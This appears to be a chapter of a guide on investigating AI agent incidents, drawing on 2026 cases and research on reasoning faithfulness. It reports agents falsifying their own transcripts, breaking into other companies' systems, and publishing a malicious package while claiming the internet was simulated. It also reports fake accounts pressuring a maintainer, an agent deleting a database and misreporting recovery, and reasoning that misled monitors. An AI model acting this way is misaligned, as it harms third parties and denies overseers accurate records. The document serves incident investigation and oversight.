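OpenAI faced this conflict twice in July 2026. OpenAI says that on July 5, after agents had compromised the Artifactory server, staff took it offline and preserved its storage. The next day they switched to a fresh server. OpenAI told METR that the switch had erased all the messages agents had left on the earlier message board. Both statements can be true if the old messages survive on the preserved storage. But METR saw no message board activity from June 26 to July 6, and only one transcript from before the switch. For that period it had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that no critical steps were missing.

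The second response began on July 20. Within hours, staff had removed 22 administrator accounts and shut down containers that the agents had created. They also reinstalled compromised machines and began to rebuild the whole cluster. Attackers with that much access have to be removed quickly, so an organization cannot wait for a reviewer to arrive. But it can decide in advance that responders will copy a machine's disk and memory before reinstalling it, and will write down anything they had no time to copy.

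Preserving a model can also prevent investigators from using it. OpenAI stopped all use of the research model on July 25 and moved its weights to restricted storage. The company told METR that its own researchers could not use the model either. This precaution was reasonable because the model had just broken into another company, but it ruled out resampling during METR's investigation. A plan for preserving evidence should therefore include an isolated environment where investigators can run the model again.

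Whoever collects the files should also compute a hash of each one, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching hash shows that the file has not changed since collection, but not that its contents were accurate at that point.

### Ranking records by who could write them

Records of the same event differ in value depending on who produced them and who could have changed them.

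The weakest evidence is text that the agent wrote itself, such as summaries, status reports, notes to other agents and descriptions of code changes. These texts prove what the agent told someone, but not that any of it happened. They also give the reviewer leads, and a false statement in them may be an important finding. Sometimes even their authorship is uncertain. Agents on the OpenAI message board ran into impersonation and developed a way to sign their messages. METR found that 19 of them had published keys for this purpose by July 13.

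Records made by the software that runs the agent are stronger evidence, and the transcript is the main one. The agent chooses its commands but does not normally write the replies, so a transcript is good evidence of what the agent attempted and saw. It is weaker evidence of effects elsewhere, because a reply of "done" does not show what changed on the other machine. A transcript can also accurately record an inaccurate statement, as the Claude Mythos 5 transcript does with the model's repeated claim that the internet around it was simulated.

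The strongest records come from systems the agent could not write to, such as a network provider's traffic log or the affected party's own server log. They show which requests arrived and how the system responded, but seldom who was behind them or why. When Hugging Face first described the attack, in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it had more than 17,000 recorded events but still did not know which model was responsible.

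Hugging Face's later account, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes at length, shows the same limit. Hugging Face had reconstructed the actions in detail, but it described a single agent trying to steal the solutions to its test. METR counted roughly 700 agents, most of them interested in the scorer. The number of agents and their purpose were much easier to see from OpenAI's side.

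Investigators can easily overestimate how far a record was from the agent's reach. Hugging Face rebuilt about 17,600 actions largely from logs retrieved from an outside machine that the attackers had used as a base. The attackers had full control of that machine, so they could in principle have altered the logs. The reconstruction is more credible because Hugging Face compared those logs with records from its own platform, but the agents had also gained full control of at least one of its production machines. OpenAI's copy of the message board is open to similar doubt because staff made it on July 20, and agents had administrator access to the cluster hosting the board by July 19. METR saw agents try to edit or delete messages but saw none succeed, and it considered a material change unlikely.

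A reviewer should therefore ask, for each record and each period, whether the agent could have written to the record at that time, because an agent's access can change within days.

Agreement between records is the strongest evidence when neither party could have copied the other. On July 20 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials it had found. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, and OpenAI's server name and an outside storage account appeared in both companies' evidence. OpenAI took these matches as grounds to link the two investigations. The published reports are less independent, because OpenAI's report drew partly on METR's work and METR relied on OpenAI's and Hugging Face's timelines for some technical details. A fact that appears in all three reports may therefore come from a single source.

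The reports also disagree in places. OpenAI describes an agent that found 14 Hugging Face credentials on July 10, while METR describes one that found two working credentials that day. These may be different counts of the same discovery, but checking that would require the underlying records.

### How accurate are medical notes?

Hospital reviewers have long relied on a record written largely by the people whose care they are reviewing. *How Accurate Is the Medical Record?* (Weiner and colleagues, 2020) reported a test of such records against audio recordings. Actors posing as patients secretly recorded visits to 36 physicians, and the researchers compared 105 of the resulting notes with the audio. Nine in ten notes had at least one error, and there were 636 errors in total. In 455 cases the note left out something that had come up in the visit, and in 181 it included something that had not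 happened.

Doctors in the United States often bill according to the work they document. Because of the errors, 21 notes supported a higher charge than the recording did, while only four supported a lower one. This does not prove dishonesty, since doctors' software can fill in standard findings automatically. Berdahl and colleagues had found a similar pattern in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (2019), in which observers followed trainee doctors in emergency departments. Recordings confirmed only about 39% of the body systems that the doctors documented having asked about, and the observers confirmed about 53% of the documented physical examinations.

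Both studies suggest that an agent's summary of its own work may omit things that happened and include steps that didn't. Training also rewards models for appearing to complete tasks, so errors in the summary may tend to overstate success, as errors in medical notes tend to increase bills. A company's account of its own incident calls for the same caution, since either account can mislead without being deliberately false.

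The recordings let the researchers check the medical notes against what was said, much as an outside log lets investigators check a transcript against what happened. Without the recordings, the researchers could not have told whether a fluent note was accurate.

### Transcripts that agents had falsified

A doctor can write a misleading note but usually cannot alter a recording made by someone else. Some of OpenAI's agents, however, interfered with their own transcripts. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it evaluated (about 7%). At some points in the affected transcripts, the recorded command or its output did not match what had actually run.

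All the cases METR found were small tests and easy to recognize once someone looked. In one, a command that should have returned one word returned another. METR looked for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none, but acknowledged that successful tampering might leave no trace in the transcript. The true share is probably somewhat above 7%, because the AI-run search missed several cases that METR knew about. METR's first search, which was for deception of any kind, missed the falsification. METR found the cases only when it followed up that search and then looked specifically for tampering.

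According to their written reasoning, the agents falsified evidence because they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved the task in the intended way. In the cases METR saw, they never described the falsification as a way to fool people. OpenAI had no such scorer, but the falsification still damaged evidence that human investigators needed later.

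METR's transcripts came mainly from agents that had found the message board, where the methods circulated, so the 7% is not a rate for AI agents in general. But the finding means a reviewer can no longer assume a transcript is accurate simply because software produced it.

Agents often edited the log files they could find inside their own environment, but this did not affect the transcripts METR read, which OpenAI had recorded through a separate mechanism. METR found no case in which an agent changed an earlier entry in these transcripts, but it could not rule this out, particularly because agents compromised more of OpenAI's systems after July 13. Developers should copy each entry, as it is made, to storage the agent cannot reach.

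Accidental gaps were more common than falsification. Most of the transcripts were missing a little activity, partly because the software sometimes reset an agent's container and wiped its recent history.

In the Claude incidents, by contrast, Anthropic found that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions, and each incident involved a single copy of a model working alone. This is reassuring about those runs, but Anthropic was examining its own models, and there were only seven runs. If 7% of all such runs involved falsification, the chance of finding none in seven would still be about 60% (0.93⁷).

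### Reconciling three records: an invented example

Suppose a company tells an agent to download a customer's March invoices and change nothing. Two days later the customer reports missing files. The reviewer has three records: the agent's closing summary, the transcript, and the customer's file server access log, which the agent could not edit.

| Event | Agent's summary | Transcript | Customer's access log | Finding |
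|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login | "Started at 14:00" | 14:00 | 14:02 | The customer's clock is two minutes ahead |
| Download | "Exported all 212 invoices" | 212 requests, 9 of which timed out | 203 files sent | The agent received 203 invoices at most |
| Permission check | No mention | 14:17, with the reply "deletion allowed" | No entry | Unresolved |
| Deletion | "No files changed" | 14:18, one command to delete a folder, with the reply "done" | 14:20, 31 files deleted | The agent deleted 31 files |
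| Second login | No mention | Ends at 14:22 | 14:41, same password, 4 files sent | Unresolved |

The reviewer starts by aligning the two logs' clocks. The login and the deletion both appear two minutes later in the customer's log, so a constant clock difference explains the gap. If the difference had varied, the reviewer would have had to match events by their content.

The summary is wrong about the download, because the access log lists 203 files sent. A timeout in the transcript means only that no reply arrived in time, and the server might still have sent the file.

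If a permission check appears in the transcript but not in the server's log, the server may not log such checks, the agent's software may have answered from a stored copy without contacting the server, or the transcript entry may be false. The reviewer can ask the customer to make the same check now and see whether it appears in the log. If it does, the reviewer should find out whether the software stores answers. If the software doesn't store them, the reviewer should examine the earlier part of the transcript for signs of interference.

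The transcript shows that the agent issued the deletion command, and the customer's log shows what the command deleted. Both records are needed, because the command did not list the folder's contents and the log records only which password was used, not who used it. The summary's statement that "no files changed" is false. The three records do not establish whether the agent meant to mislead anyone, so the reviewer should not write that it hid the deletion.

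The **second login** happened at 14:39 on the transcript's clock, 17 minutes after the transcript ends. The recording may have stopped while the agent was still working. When METR tried to trace 100 messages, 3 had apparently come from agents after their transcripts had ended. Alternatively, another copy of the agent or a person may have used the password. The reviewer can look for other runs that had the same password and ask the customer which network address the login came from. Until then, the report lists the login as unresolved.

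The finished timeline should show which records support each finding, so readers can see that two independent records support the deletion but only the transcript supports the permission check.

### Using AI models to read the evidence

METR relied on AI models because of the volume of text. A single transcript of three million tokens is roughly two million words of English, which would take a person more than 130 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Hugging Face reported that a reconstruction that would usually take days took hours with AI agents.

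Hugging Face's first attempt failed because the commercial models it tried refused to process the material. Their safety filters could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, which it ran on its own computers. METR also encountered such filters, and OpenAI gave it a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without them. An organization should choose and test a model for this work before an incident occurs.

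A model that agrees to read the evidence may still misreport it. METR's analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and often didn't present the most important findings prominently. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and METR did not notice for some time. Another described differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. METR judged that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would not have made most of these errors. It also said the investigation would have been completely infeasible without AI in the time available.

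A second AI opinion may not correct the first. An analysis agent played down the malicious change to Hugging Face's code mentioned in the previous section. METR asked another agent to review the case. The second agent replied that the first account might have overstated how concerning the behavior was, citing in part the approval of the change by other agents on the message board.

Anthropic relied heavily on models as graders, for example to decide whether a passage of reasoning acknowledged real-world harm. Its staff designed the graders and read through flagged outputs but could not check everything. Anthropic is most confident in comparisons between conditions and advises more caution about any single rate. If a grader misses a third of harmful actions in both halves of an experiment, both rates will be too low, but the difference will still point in the right direction. This reasoning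 fails if the grader makes more mistakes in one half than in the other. If claims of a simulation sway a grader's judgments, as they did with one of Anthropic's monitors, they could distort a comparison between transcripts with and without such claims.

People can measure these errors by labeling a sample by hand. The sample should be chosen at random, before anyone labeling it sees the AI's conclusions. Whole transcripts are too long, so the sample should consist of passages or individual actions, each with enough of the surrounding text for readers to understand it. Two people should label each item separately without knowing the AI's label. Their disagreements show how clear the definition is.

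The sample has to include material that the AI did not flag. Suppose an AI reader flags 96 of 1,300 transcripts as falsified, and people then check 100 of the other 1,204 and find three more. That suggests the AI missed about 36 cases and raises the estimated share of falsified transcripts from 7% to about 10%. Because the sample is small, the number of missed cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 100. Sampling works for fairly common behavior, but adding known cases to the collection is a better test for very rare behavior, as the previous section explained.

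Some checks do not depend on anyone's judgment of a text. METR's tracing of randomly chosen messages, described in the previous section, reveals missing material. Its analysis agent found the exact action behind 93 of the 100 messages and the probable author of six more, but could not identify the author of one. One failure in 100 is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 5%. A reviewer can also draw commands at random from the transcripts and look for their effects in the outside log. This second check is the most likely to expose a falsified entry. Software can do the searching in both checks, because a person can quickly confirm a match.

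### Retention and privacy

None of these checks is possible if the records have been deleted. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers store complete logs for a default period and extend it if an investigation becomes necessary. When they wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt out of storage entirely, so investigators may have no records to examine.

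Thirty days is short compared with the 81 days Anthropic took to tell the Philadelphia police about the false tip, or the months it took to find the January break-in. Both cases arose in Anthropic's own runs, not customers' data, so the 30-day limit may not have applied. But a company that ran a customer's agent under such a limit could easily lose the transcript before anyone complained. Ezell and colleagues suggest storing records longer where an incident would be more likely or more serious, such as when an agent handles money or can access a user's accounts. The organization also needs a way to suspend automatic deletion as soon as someone suspects an incident.

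Keeping logs longer increases the risk to the people whose information is in them. A transcript may contain a user's private requests, the contents of their files, and any passwords the agent came across. After a break-in, it may also contain the victim's data. Ezell and colleagues propose redacted logs for incident reports, with fuller versions available to investigators on request. Running the analysis in-house also reduced this risk for Hugging Face, because neither the attackers' data nor the stolen credentials left its systems.

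Redaction can remove evidence too. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations partly because both had records of the same credentials. If either company had blacked them out, that link would have been lost. A safer method is to replace each password or name with a code that stays the same throughout the file, and keep the key to the codes separately under tighter control. Investigators can then follow one credential through several records without seeing it.

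## Reading the agent's stated reasoning and asking it questions

Even a complete transcript of what a model wrote may not explain why it acted. An agent's stated reasoning consists of the text it writes before acting and any explanation it gives afterwards. Researchers call that reasoning faithful to the extent that it reports what actually caused the action. In 2026 Anthropic published two accounts of the same incidents, six weeks apart, which differ mainly in how far they treat the models' stated reasoning as faithful.

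### How Anthropic's explanation changed

On July 30 Anthropic wrote that its Claude models had attacked real systems because they believed everything they could reach was part of a simulated exercise. It called this belief arguably reasonable, since it had told the models in their prompt that they had no internet access. On that view, the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models.

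Much of the evidence came from what the models had written. Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package in a public software registry, wrote early on that the internet might be real and that publishing the package would then be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It later dismissed that possibility because it did not recognize the issuers of the security certificates it came across and took the systems' 2026 date as proof of staging, although the certificates and the date were both genuine.

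Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, withdrew this explanation. By then Anthropic had questioned copies of the models and rerun parts of the transcripts. It concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted evidence selectively, in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless about possible harm. It found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

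The two explanations call for different remedies. If the models had only trusted a false statement in their instructions, correcting the instructions and closing the connection would have solved most of the problem. A model that interprets evidence in a way that favors finishing its task may do the same elsewhere, even with accurate instructions.

### Questioning copies of Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic first checked whether the model could recognize real systems. It showed each tool output from the run, without the rest of the transcript, to a separate copy of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labeled new evidence as real in only three cases, about 1%. It had described 72% of the outputs as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

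These figures are not quite comparable. The copies had to answer, while the running model could ignore the question. But even excluding the outputs it ignored, the running model called the evidence real less than 2% of the time. More seriously, the copies had not seen the prompt, which gave the running model a reason, though a mistaken one, to read ambiguous signs as evidence of a simulation. Good simulations also look real, so the copies might have called some simulated output real too. A reviewer who repeats this experiment should include output from a known simulation and run a second version in which the copies see the original prompt.

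The model's answers also depended on when Anthropic interrupted the run to question it. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. That figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. Anthropic took the early answers as a sign that the model may have knowingly risked harm.

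The later decline has at least two possible explanations. The model may have become more committed to a convenient conclusion, or its answers may have reflected the growing amount of its own text that described everything as simulated. In either case, the model would have seemed to know the risk if a reviewer had asked at action 75, but sincerely unaware of it if the reviewer had asked only at publication.

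The model's answers also varied with who it was told would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, and in 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators would not read. Anthropic suggests that the model holds back its concerns when it communicates with people. Calling the question private may also suggest to the model that it has something to confess. Anthropic did not consider the effect large, but it shows that the answers depended on more than the evidence about the systems.

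Sometimes the model admitted a small chance of harm, usually as a hedge such as "10% chance". Anthropic then asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, the model withdrew the hedge and asserted that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%. At action 81, for example, it had put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When challenged, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2% at most, although it had seen no new evidence. Anthropic reasons that when two answers contradict, at least one cannot be an honest report of what the model believes.

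### How the wording changes the answer

People's accounts of an event also change with the wording of the question. In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (1974), Loftus and Palmer showed students films of car crashes. Students who were asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed" into each other estimated about 41 miles an hour on average, while those asked with the verb "contacted" estimated about 32.

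Claude Opus 4.7 gave similarly unstable answers about the real company it had attacked. When Anthropic asked whether it was authorized to access the system, it said yes in 75% of samples. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's production system, the model conceded in every answer that it had no such permission. The follow-up question almost supplies the correct answer, so the concessions are weak evidence of what the model would have said unprompted.

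A third wording was more useful. Anthropic asked the model what the system was and had it divide its probability among three options. On average, the model gave 47% to a real company that had made an arrangement with the organizers, 27% to a system built for the exercise and 25% to an unrelated real company. These answers suggest that the model may have assumed an arrangement nobody had mentioned, and investigators can look for that specific assumption in the transcript.

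Anthropic told the internal research model, which had broken into a third party's system, that it had treated signs of a simulation as decisive and explained away signs that the environment was real. It then asked the model whether this was biased. Every answer conceded at least some bias, and 28% also concluded that the environment was real. Anthropic contrasted this apparent candor with Mythos 5's behavior. But the question contained the accusation, and language models often agree with what a user suggests, so these answers may not reflect candor. Investigators could test this by accusing other copies of the opposite bias and counting how many agree with that too.

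The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared a model's answers with its actions more directly. In its July 2026 tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious run, the model submitted a malicious code change to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. In its reasoning, the model called the people it was targeting "personas".

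Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation with simulated tools. They let some copies of each model continue the task and asked others about it. Six of the seven models often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. A correct answer to a direct question is therefore poor evidence that the model was taking the same point into account while it worked.

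The reasoning often did not mention harm. Among the runs in which a model attacked, 11% to 57% included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems, depending on the model.

Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Every clearly invalid argument they found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. Ordinary carelessness would probably produce errors in both directions, so a reviewer can look for bias by checking which conclusion a model's errors support.

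### Research on faithfulness

Outside an incident, researchers can measure how faithful a model's stated reasoning is by adding a cause they control. They ask the model the same question with and without a hint at a particular answer. If the hint changes the answer, it must have been part of the cause, and a faithful explanation would mention it.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested whether models' explanations reveal what influenced their answers. In one version, they arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and gave plausible reasons that had nothing to do with the pattern. The researchers reviewed 426 explanations for biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023),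 Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes to see whether its answer changed. They reported that the answer depended heavily on the written reasoning in some tasks and hardly at all in others.

Later models learned to reason at length before answering, which might have made their stated reasoning more faithful. Chen, Benton and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Unfaithful explanations also tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a reviewer should not take a detailed explanation as a sign of honesty.

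Training can make the problem worse. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalized a model for writing about its intention to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to keep cheating without writing about it.

An investigator cannot detect this kind of training from a transcript. If the transcript contains no suspicious reasoning, the model may have had no such plan, or it may have learned not to write one down. The developer should state whether any reward or penalty depended on the reasoning text, even by mistake, and how it checked.

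### Why the reasoning is still worth reading

Despite the September reversal, Anthropic trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions more than its other methods. It acknowledges that both depend on the model knowing why it acted and honestly saying so, whereas rerunning edited transcripts and examining the model's internal activity do not. It argues that researchers have the most experience interpreting text, while results from the other methods are sensitive to technical details and harder to interpret. This preference rests on how well researchers understand each method, so it could change as the newer ones mature.

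Reasoning text can also expose a problem even when the conclusion it states is wrong. Anthropic found five passages in which Mythos 5 saw signs that its connection was real and remarked that its plan would work either way. The model wasn't considering a harmful action in any of them, but they suggest that whether it was in a simulation mattered less to it than its repeated claims about a simulation implied.

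Some reasoning may have to be informative. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything about it, but it may need written text as working memory for a long calculation or plan. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by making the hints complicated enough to require several steps of work, and the models' reasoning showed that work. Models could learn to conceal it, but only with substantial help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated optimization against the monitor. METR reached a similar conclusion the same year in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*.

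This suggests that investigators should trust an agent's written reasoning more about how it did something than about why it considered the action acceptable. Mythos 5 spent hundreds of actions working out how to register an account with the package registry, which would have been difficult without written plans. It needed only a sentence or two to decide that the registry was simulated. That reasoning may have led it to continue, or may only have accompanied the decision.

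Experiments with monitors, which are AI models that read transcripts to catch misconduct, give mixed evidence on how much it helps to read an agent's reasoning. METR had agents carry out a hidden side task during an ordinary assignment. Monitors caught GPT-5 considerably more often when they could see its reasoning. The benefit was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps because METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning, or because monitors usually caught it without them. An investigator should ask for the original reasoning, since a summary may leave out the sentence that reveals the misconduct.

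In the Mythos 5 incident, by contrast, the reasoning misled Anthropic's monitor, which flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the commands and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. But in the internal research model's run, the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model had not written about the harm it caused.

Reviewers can allow for both possibilities by reading the evidence twice. On the first pass, they read only the instructions, commands and results, and write down what the agent appears to have done. They then read the reasoning and note each point where it changes their view. If a harmless interpretation depends entirely on the agent's description of its surroundings, reviewers should look for outside evidence to support it.

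### Training models to report their own misconduct

Developers have tried to train models to report their own actions more honestly. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI described a method in which a model finishes a task and then writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. Training rewards the report only for honesty, and admitting a violation does not lower the reward for the task itself, so the model gains no reward by concealing one. Across tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model both broke an instruction and failed to admit it in an average of 4.4% of cases.

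In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), Li, Phuong and Tan trained a model to admit simple factual mistakes when asked. The habit carried over to a quite different situation, in which an interrogator asked the model about its hidden objective.

Both methods depend on the model recognizing that it has something to report. OpenAI found that most missed confessions came from confusion rather than deliberate concealment. This limits what a confession could add in a case like Mythos 5's, because a model that has concluded that its target is simulated might report, consistently with that belief, that it attacked nobody outside the exercise. An organization can still collect such reports after every run as a low-effort way to find incidents, provided it does not clear a run just because the model reported nothing wrong.

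### Can a model observe its own workings?

A model trained to be honest may still be unable to explain accurately why it acted. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the calculation estimated the total, and another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one. It had presumably learned that explanation from human texts, separately from learning to add.

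Models seem to have some information about themselves that outsiders lack. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) found that a model could predict its own behavior on simple tasks better than a second model trained on records of that behavior. The advantage disappeared on more complex tasks, which are closer to what agents do.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tested self-observation more directly by inserting the internal pattern for a concept, such as "bread", into a running model. Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. In another experiment, Lindsey put an unrelated word into the model's previous reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey also inserted the word's concept into the model's earlier internal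 activity, the model more often accepted the word as intended and sometimes invented a reason for it.

Giving the same model the same text recreates nearly the same internal activity, so a copy that receives the full original input has a chance of drawing on whatever produced the action when it is questioned. A newer version, or a copy that receives only a summary or a transcript without the reasoning, can only interpret the action as an outsider would, even if it answers in the first person.

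### Explanations given after the event

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI agent made by the company Replit. The agent deleted his live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no changes without permission. When he questioned it, the agent wrote that it had panicked and that the database could not be restored. Lemkin later recovered the data, as Fortune reported in *AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (2025).

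The agent said Lemkin could not restore the data, which anyone could have checked by consulting Replit's documentation or trying to restore it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, later said that the company kept backups and that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents. His account makes ignorance a better explanation for the false statement than an attempt to discourage recovery, though it does not rule out such an attempt. The agent's statement that it panicked cannot be checked in this way. People often blame panic for sudden mistakes, and a model trained on their writing can produce the same explanation whatever caused the deletion.

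Someone in Lemkin's position has an urgent reason to ask the agent what can be saved. The answer may contain a useful lead, but responders should never abandon a recovery because an agent says it will fail. They should also ask an engineer who knows the system.

People give confident but mistaken explanations as well. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but none gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behavior by working out what would plausibly cause it. As evidence, they noted that observers who only heard a situation described gave much the same explanations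 as the people who had been in it.

Investigators can apply this comparison to an agent by giving the transcript to a different model, asking it why the agent acted as it did, and comparing its answer with the agent's. If the two explanations match, the agent's may still be correct, but nothing suggests that it draws on inside knowledge.

In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Ericsson and Simon replied to the broader skepticism by arguing that what people say while working on a problem can be good evidence of the information they are using. They added that accounts become less reliable when people speak later or have to explain their motives. If the same holds for agents, reasoning written just before an action deserves more weight than an explanation given afterwards. The comparison is imperfect, since training shapes an agent's reasoning in ways that have no close equivalent in a person thinking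 aloud.

Hospital interviews can be useful even when staff can't explain their own actions, because the questions concentrate on events and working conditions. A nurse may not know why she picked up the wrong syringe, but she can remember that two alarms were sounding and that the usual tray was missing. An agent can seldom add such facts, since the transcript should already contain them.

A different advantage of questioning an agent is that an investigator can put each question, or each wording of it, to a new copy stopped before the outcome. The copy has no record of the other questions or of how the case ended, both of which a nurse would remember in an interview. This removes one source of hindsight bias, the tendency to see a result as more foreseeable once it is known.

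### How to question an agent

In the invented case from the previous section, a company told an agent to download invoices and change nothing. The agent received a reply that deletion was allowed, deleted a folder of 31 files a minute later, and reported that no files had changed.

1. **Prepare the copies.** Use the version of the model that acted, with the full input it had at that moment, including its earlier reasoning. Disconnect the copies from live systems, because a copy may continue the task after answering.

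2. **Begin with neutral wording.** The opening question should not mention deletion, harm or rules. Put each question to a separate copy, except when the purpose is to see how the model responds to a challenge.

3. **Vary the phrasing.** Include versions that lean in opposite directions, and a version that describes the answer as private. If the answers follow the wording, report that instead of choosing the most convincing one.

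4. **Ask at several points in the run.** Here these would include the start of the task, the moments before and after the permission reply, and the moment after the deletion. Answers from before the action are free of any need to justify it.

5. **Repeat each question.** A single answer may be unusual. Even if none of 20 copies mentions the instruction to change nothing, the true rate could be as high as about 14%. Repeated answers from one point resemble each other because they share the same context, so after a certain number it is better to add another point than more samples.

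The questions might look like this:

| Purpose | Question |
|---|---|
| Open description | What are you doing, and what do you plan to do next? |
| Facts | Which files will your next command affect? |
| Permission | What, if anything, allows you to delete this folder? |
| Opposite wording | What, if anything, forbids you to delete this folder? |
| Challenge, asked last | Your instructions were to change nothing. Why are you continuing? |

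Suppose the investigator asks 20 copies of the agent at each point what forbids the deletion. Before the permission reply, 18 cite the instruction to change nothing, but just after it only six do. The investigator also finds no mention of the instruction in the transcript's reasoning between the reply and the deletion.

The answers suggest that the agent treated a technical permission as if it overrode the customer's instruction. This is a hypothesis, and the investigator should state what would count against it. If the agent deletes the folder just as often when the reply does not mention permission, the explanation is probably wrong. Until someone has run that test, the investigator should record how many copies gave each answer, the exact question, and the point in the run at which it was asked, and should not write that the agent believed it had permission.

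## Testing explanations by running the agent again

The answers from copies of the invoice agent suggested that a technical reply, "deletion allowed", had overridden the customer's instruction to change nothing. An investigator can test this by resampling, which means changing the reply and running the agent from that point many times. A hospital would not endanger a second patient to repeat an event. The closest it can come is to stage the event in a training room, where the staff know it is an exercise and have time for only a few repetitions.

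### The invoice case, replayed

The investigator first picks the point in the transcript from which to rerun the agent. The agent received the reply at 14:17 and deleted the folder at 14:18, so the replayed transcript should end right after the reply, before the agent's next reasoning. If it ended later, it would include the agent's stated decision to delete the folder, and the runs would mostly show that the agent does what it has just said it will do. Runs started much earlier would take different courses, and many would never reach the folder.

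Before rerunning the agent, the investigator writes down the rival explanations and what each one predicts. If the reply overrode the instruction, the agent should delete less often when the reply does not mention deletion. If the agent mistook the folder, which the customer had named "old_exports", for leftovers from its own download, it should delete less often when the folder is named "signed_contracts".

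Each edited version changes only one of these things. The investigator also needs a version that rewords the reply without changing its meaning, since any edit can slightly change a model's behavior. The investigator runs the copies against a simulated file server and collects perhaps 100 continuations of each version. If the true rate is near 50%, 100 runs will usually measure it to within ten percentage points, and 400 runs to within five.

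A grader, usually another AI model, then decides whether each run contains the action under study. The investigator fixes the definition in advance, for example any command that deletes or overwrites a customer file within ten actions, and does not tell the grader which version it is reading. Suppose these are the results:

| Version | Runs with a deletion, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Original transcript | 60 |
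| Reply reworded, same meaning | 57 |
| Reply does not mention deletion | 18 |
| Folder renamed "signed_contracts" | 55 |

Removing the permission lowered the rate by 42 points (95% confidence interval about 30 to 54), so the reply was clearly a contributing condition. It was not the whole cause, because 18 runs still ended in a deletion. Renaming the folder lowered the rate by five points, but the interval runs from −9 to 19, so the name may have had a modest effect or none. The agent left the files in place in 40 of the 100 unedited runs, so the deletion was neither rare nor inevitable.

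### Why Claude Mythos 5 kept going

In Anthropic's first account, Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package because it mistook the real internet for a simulation. If so, evidence that the internet was real should have made it hold back. Anthropic replayed five turns from each of two points. At action 58, the model was exploring the systems it could reach and had done nothing harmful. At action 67, it was about to commit to the upload. The researchers added signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate details, to the preceding output in some replays and signs of a fake one in others.

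At action 67, the realistic cues increased how often the model said its target might be real, from about 11% of runs to 88%. It acted outside its test environment in about 45% of runs, whichever cues it saw. At action 58, it did so in 74% to 89% of runs, and again the cues made no clear difference. In one run the model wrote "looks like the real index… or a very complete simulation… proceeding regardless".

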